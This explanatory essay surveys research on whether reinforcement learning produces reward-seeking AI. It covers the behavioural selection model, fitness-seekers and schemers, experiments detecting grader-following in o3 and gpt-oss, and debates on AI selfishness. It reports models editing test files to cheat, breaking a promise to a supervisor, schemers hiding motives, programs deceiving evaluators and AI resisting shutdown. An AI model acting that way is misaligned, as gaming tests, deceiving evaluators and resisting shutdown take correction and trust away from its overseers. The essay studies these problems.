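In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning does not generally produce "reward optimizers", which he defined as agents that reliably prefer getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. His reason was that the reward in a policy-gradient step only scales the update. He was opposing a view common among writers on AI risk at the time, that a very capable system trained by reinforcement learning would want reward above all.

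Suppose someone trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button that updates its network each time it succeeds. Just before each press, the network has been processing the rubbish and the bin, so the update strengthens the calculations it uses to recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates. But its training has not strengthened any tendency to seek updates, and pressing the button itself would make it more likely to press buttons and less likely to collect rubbish. Turner argued that a robot that cares about collecting rubbish will therefore not press the button.

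Training selects the agents that get the most reward, but it does not follow from this alone that they seek reward. Turner pointed out that the same inference fails for evolution and inclusive fitness, and that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training. These arguments do not show that reward-seeking is rare.

Turner limited his argument to policy-gradient methods and noted that he had not analysed training that starts from a language model. The starting point matters because a language model has already been trained on text about rewards, and about AI systems that pursue them, before its reinforcement learning begins, whereas a robot that learns from scratch has no concept of reward for the early updates to strengthen. Turner has since withdrawn the part of his argument that overlooked this. He now considers reward optimisers more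 likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect ordinary training to produce one spontaneously.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "goal", which can mean either a state that an agent acts to bring about or a measure of its success. *Two notions of a goal* points out that an AI system whose training has ended chooses actions without still learning from feedback, while people do both at the same time. Reward is a measure of success during training, but Turner claims that the trained agent does not usually act to get it.

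### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a more systematic way to infer an AI system's motivations from how it was selected. Their behavioural selection model treats the system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that influence the system's actions. A pattern has a lot of influence if the system would act very differently without it. Training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence.

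Some of these patterns are motivations. In the model, a motivation for X is a pattern that favours actions it expects to lead to X. X can be anything from gaining long-term power to closing every open bracket. Mallen offers this as a way to predict behaviour and does not claim that the network contains anything resembling a desire. The model is informative only if someone specifies X in advance.

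The analysis has three steps, which the authors illustrate with a coding agent.

1. Draw a diagram of causes and effects. The agent's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. Its actions affect both, and the reward determines which patterns still have influence when the company deploys the agent. That influence has further effects, such as how much power the agent has years later.
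2. Choose something on the diagram as X, and suppose that a pattern in the agent pursues it.
3. Work out whether pursuing X competently would also increase the pattern's own influence.

Suppose the agent wants a high number in the file where the program logs its rewards. If it cannot edit the file, it has to earn a high reward, and training strengthens the motivation. If it can edit the file, it may do that instead, which changes the logged number but not the reward that training uses. Whether selection favours a motivation can therefore depend on what the agent can do.

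The model also explains why flawed rewards are a problem. If the reward is the number of tests passed out of ten, and one test contains an error that makes a correct program fail it, an agent can pass all ten only by adding a special case for the faulty test. The last column of the table shows what each agent would do if its developers credibly offered it a high reward for something harmful.

| What the agent wants | Tests passed in training | Response to the offer |
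|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, as the developers intend | 9 | Refuses |
| Reward | 10 | Accepts |
| Influence after deployment | 10 | Refuses, because accepting could stop the developers from deploying it |
| Long-term power | 10 | Refuses, for the same reason |
| Correct programs, and also passing any faulty test it meets | 10 | Depends on its other drives |

The agent with the intended motivation earns the least, and the other four earn the same as each other. Counting tests cannot distinguish those four, and the offer identifies only the one that wants reward.

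### Fitness-seekers, schemers and mixtures

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* sorts the motivations that do best under selection into three families. Fitness here means how much a pattern's actions add to its own influence, by analogy with biological fitness. A fitness-seeker wants influence after deployment for its own sake, or wants a close cause of it, such as reward. A schemer wants something that influence would lead to, such as long-term power, and earns reward as a means to that end. The third family is mixtures of narrower drives that together earn a high reward, like those of the last agent in the table.

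Fitness-seekers can want different things. Some training methods strengthen each action in proportion to its return, which is the reward that follows the action, with later rewards counting for less. If a reward one step away counts for half as much, an action that brings 3 now has a return of 3, and an action that brings 5 at the next step has a return of 2.5. An agent that wants the largest total reward takes the 5, while an agent that wants the largest return on its current action takes the 3. Language models usually get a single reward at the end, so both agents would then behave the same way in training. Redwood Research suggests that the agent that wants the largest return on its current action might be safer, because it could hardly take over the world with one action.

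Developers also select among systems by testing them and retraining the ones that misbehave. A system that wants reward on its current task may reveal this during testing, since it has no reason to care what happens to it afterwards. Redwood Research warns that removing such systems could leave influence-seekers or schemers, which have a reason to hide their motives. Passing more tests would then be weaker evidence of good motives than it seems.

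### Which motivation a network starts with

When several motivations earn the same reward, factors other than reward determine which ones the AI ends up with. Mallen calls these factors implicit priors and compares the model to Bayesian reasoning, in which a conclusion depends on both the starting probabilities and the new evidence.

One such factor is what the network learned before reinforcement learning. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the intended motivation in the coding example, to write correct programs, starts with 99 percent of the influence and the motivation to pass every test has 1 percent. If influence grew as the shares of clones do, each round of training would multiply the ratio of the test-passing motivation's influence to the intended one's by 10/9. The test-passing motivation would have about 8 percent of the influence after 20 rounds and would reach equal influence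 only after 44. If developers stopped training before then, the intended motivation would still have most of the influence. Mallen similarly does not expect real systems to behave in whatever way earns the most reward, because training does not optimise them that thoroughly.

Other factors favour different families. A single motivation that applies everywhere may be simpler for a network to store than dozens of specialised drives, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. Habits need less reasoning, which favours mixtures. A schemer has to keep track of why reward serves its long-term goal, and if it only ever needs to earn reward, that reasoning may degrade and leave a reward-seeker. Many long-term goals would lead to scheming, which favours schemers, but counting possible goals is a poor guide unless networks are about equally likely to learn each of them. Nobody has measured how these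 factors balance out.

In 2026 Mallen acknowledged that the model leaves out the effect of reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of AI motivations. Much of what people want comes from culture rather than from what helped their ancestors reproduce. AI systems that keep long-term memories and exchange ideas could likewise change their goals after deployment. The order of events during training may also matter, because an AI system penalised early on for a clumsy form of cheating may never try a subtler form that would have earned more reward.

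### Testing whether models follow their graders

In older experiments, systems often scored well without aiming at the score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe two examples in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. An agent that earned reward for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead, and a program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both systems learned something that happened to correlate with success in training.

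A language model may also learn what earns a good score from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, and could then aim at that score directly. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

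To separate them, the researchers gave two copies of a model different beliefs by training each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. The first copy's documents described a grader that preferred double quotation marks in computer code and company leaders who preferred single ones. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the first copy then used far more double quotation marks than the second, the model was following the grader's preference. The documents described only what the grader and the leaders liked, so they contained no AI behaviour for the model to imitate.

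The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a model may recognise such a statement as a test. Some models had chosen the users' preference because they thought graders would reward it. An earlier version of the method, which described only one party's preference, had also failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law required a certain coding style, and adopted it because it assumed the leaders would comply with the law.

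As a check, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the company's leaders. The method identified the right party in most cases, except that the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. This was perhaps partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

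They then applied the method to four stages of the reinforcement learning behind o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, using versions without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided more with the grader as training went on, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users, company leaders and European law.

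Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leaders wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
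|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The method resembles Dickinson's test of whether a rat presses a lever only from habit. The late version changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed, so its promise-breaking was more than a fixed habit. This is good evidence that a goal of scoring well, or something close to it, guided the model on these tasks.

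But the method cannot show whether the grader's approval is a model's final goal or a means to another goal, so it does not separate reward-seekers from schemers. It compares only the parties the researchers chose, and something else might influence the model more than any of them. The evidence of growth during training also comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks.

Højmark and colleagues summarise related evidence that Anthropic found inside its models. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader it never mentioned. When researchers pushed Claude Fable 5's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. The second result is stronger because it shows that the representation affected what the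 model did.

### Cheating and the motives behind it

In reward hacking, a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend, such as by writing the expected answers to tests into its program. A model can do this from habit without caring about the reward itself, although people often cite reward hacking as evidence against Turner. He has pointed out that when Anthropic gradually encouraged a version of Claude to rewrite its own reward function in a 2024 experiment, the model did so in well under 1 percent of trials.

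Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. They measured how much more often each model used a particular coding style when it believed that the grader, rather than a rival party, preferred it. Training on the cheatable tasks raised the average gap from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. The documents had never mentioned this form of cheating, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have acquired a general tendency to follow its grader. Kimi K2.5 learned to cheat in the same way but showed much less of this tendency. How often a model cheats is therefore a poor measure of how much it is motivated by reward.

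Other experiments have tested whether teaching a model good values first prevents it from learning bad behaviour. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, a short constitution with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain form.

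The original model's rate of harmful answers to the rewritten requests rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 training steps. The models that had learned the constitution reached 60 percent by then, and after 120 steps they gave harmful answers about as often as the original. Learning the constitution therefore only slowed the change. A version trained without the rule against harm changed about as slowly, so the delay did not come from that rule in particular.

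The models with a constitution also argued that their rules did not apply before 92 percent of their harmful answers, for example because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did so before only 34 percent of its harmful answers. These results show that reward can produce behaviour that scores well even when it contradicts what a model has learned to value, but they don't establish that the model has a goal of scoring well. A reward-seeker would answer the rewritten requests and refuse the plain ones, but so would a model that had merely learned to treat them differently.

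In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. On new tasks that were impossible to pass honestly, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 percent, and the models with a constitution also learned to cheat. But the models with a constitution cheated less than the original on short writing tasks that revealed how to exploit the scoring. We would expect general reward-seekers to exploit the writing tasks too, so these models seem better described as having a mixture of drives that differ between settings.

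Earlier in 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can help the behaviour carry over to new situations. Khursheed and colleagues compared constitutions that gave different reasons, or no reason, for the same rules. The reasons made little difference to how well the rules held up under the opposing reward.

Learning to cheat can also change a model's behaviour in other settings. Anthropic researchers reported this in a November 2025 study of reward hacking in the company's own training tasks, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Misaligned behaviour increased when models began to cheat, but not in models that never learned to. When training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, models learned to cheat but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had not learned to cheat.

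This supports Turner's view that reward does not by itself determine a model's goals, since the effect of rewarding an act depended on how the training presented it. *Shallow Beliefs* also trained a model on documents meant to instil the belief that cheating is compatible with good behaviour. The model defended this belief under questioning and in debate, but still became misaligned when it later learned to cheat. A model's statements about cheating may therefore be an unreliable guide to how learning to cheat will affect it.

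### AI systems that design their successors

Developers choose which AI systems to train further, copy or abandon, so selection also operates between systems. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris models what might happen if AI programs designed their successors and people decided how much computing power each program's successors received. In the model, this amount is the program's fitness.

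Biological mutations are mostly small and random, and later mutations can roughly reverse them. Harris replaces them with an endlessly branching tree of programs. Each program proposes each of its possible successors with some probability. A successor may have little in common with the program that proposed it, and no line of descent ever returns to an earlier program. People set each program's fitness but do not control what it proposes.

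This process meets the fifth condition on the checklist for optimisers, because people specify the objective separately from the programs, but fitness still need not rise. If every program proposes only less fit successors, fitness can fall towards zero, however carefully people reward the better programs.

A program's long-run success depends on the fitness of its whole line of descendants. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A's line is twice the size of B's. By the third generation, B's line is ahead by 2.25 to 2, and by the tenth it is about 19 times as large as A's. Harris measures long-run success with a lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's line of descendants grows per generation in the long run. It is 1 for A and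 1.5 for B.

He proves that mean fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, such as 1 percent, of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more copies like itself. Good designs then cannot disappear through bad redesign, and the lines with the fittest locked copies outgrow the rest. Without an upper limit, extremely fit new programs can keep appearing and produce many useless successors, so a large part of the population may have very low fitness at any time.

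Programs with high fitness are good for people only if people reward the right things. Harris considers a case in which evaluators give programs computing power for both real capability and successful deception. If capability can add up to 10 to a program's fitness and deception up to 5, a deceptive program with a capability of 6 can score 11 and beat an honest one with a capability of 9. Under the same two conditions, selection eventually drives both traits to their maximum if they vary independently. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving people.

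None of this requires the programs to want fitness. Harris treats the successors a program proposes as a mechanical result of its code, and thinks attributing intentions to programs is unhelpful here. The model leaves out communication between programs, the combining of code from different lines, and any response to what people do, so it is better evidence about which traits a selection rule could favour than about what real systems will become.

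### Whether selection would make AI systems selfish

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and countries would subject AI systems to natural selection, which would make them selfish and power-seeking. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They deny that selfishness follows, because the conditions don't specify what does the selecting.

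Blind selection tends to favour animals that protect themselves and gather resources, since these usually leave more offspring. Dog breeders, by contrast, have often selected against aggression by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are currently closer to domestic animals, because people decide which ones to develop, release or discard. They count a system as selfish if one of its unconditional goals is to keep existing, whatever its designers want. Developers have reasons to select against such systems. But domestication does not guarantee safety, because an army could breed AI weapons as deliberately as some breeders produce fighting dogs.

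Hendrycks replies that competition will push developers to select for effectiveness and give up control. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines compete partly on safety and a serious accident can help bankrupt an airline. They admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has far more uses and its workings are harder to understand. But they note that breeders shaped animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. This is a fair answer to the claim that obscurity makes selection blind. However, breeders could usually see the traits they cared about, and an AI developer may not be able to see a system's motives.

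A system that understood the selection criteria could pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would do this only if it were already selfish, so deception cannot explain how selfishness arose. They also see no reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Harris's result weakens their first argument, because a trait that misleads evaluators can spread without any motive behind it. It does not refute the second, because developers in his model cannot change their criteria when they discover deception. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether developers can detect such traits.

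Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, selection over many generations could favour systems that resist being switched off. Even then, they think, intelligent systems might plan their own successors instead of leaving the outcome to blind selection. Their descendants' traits would then depend on those systems' goals.
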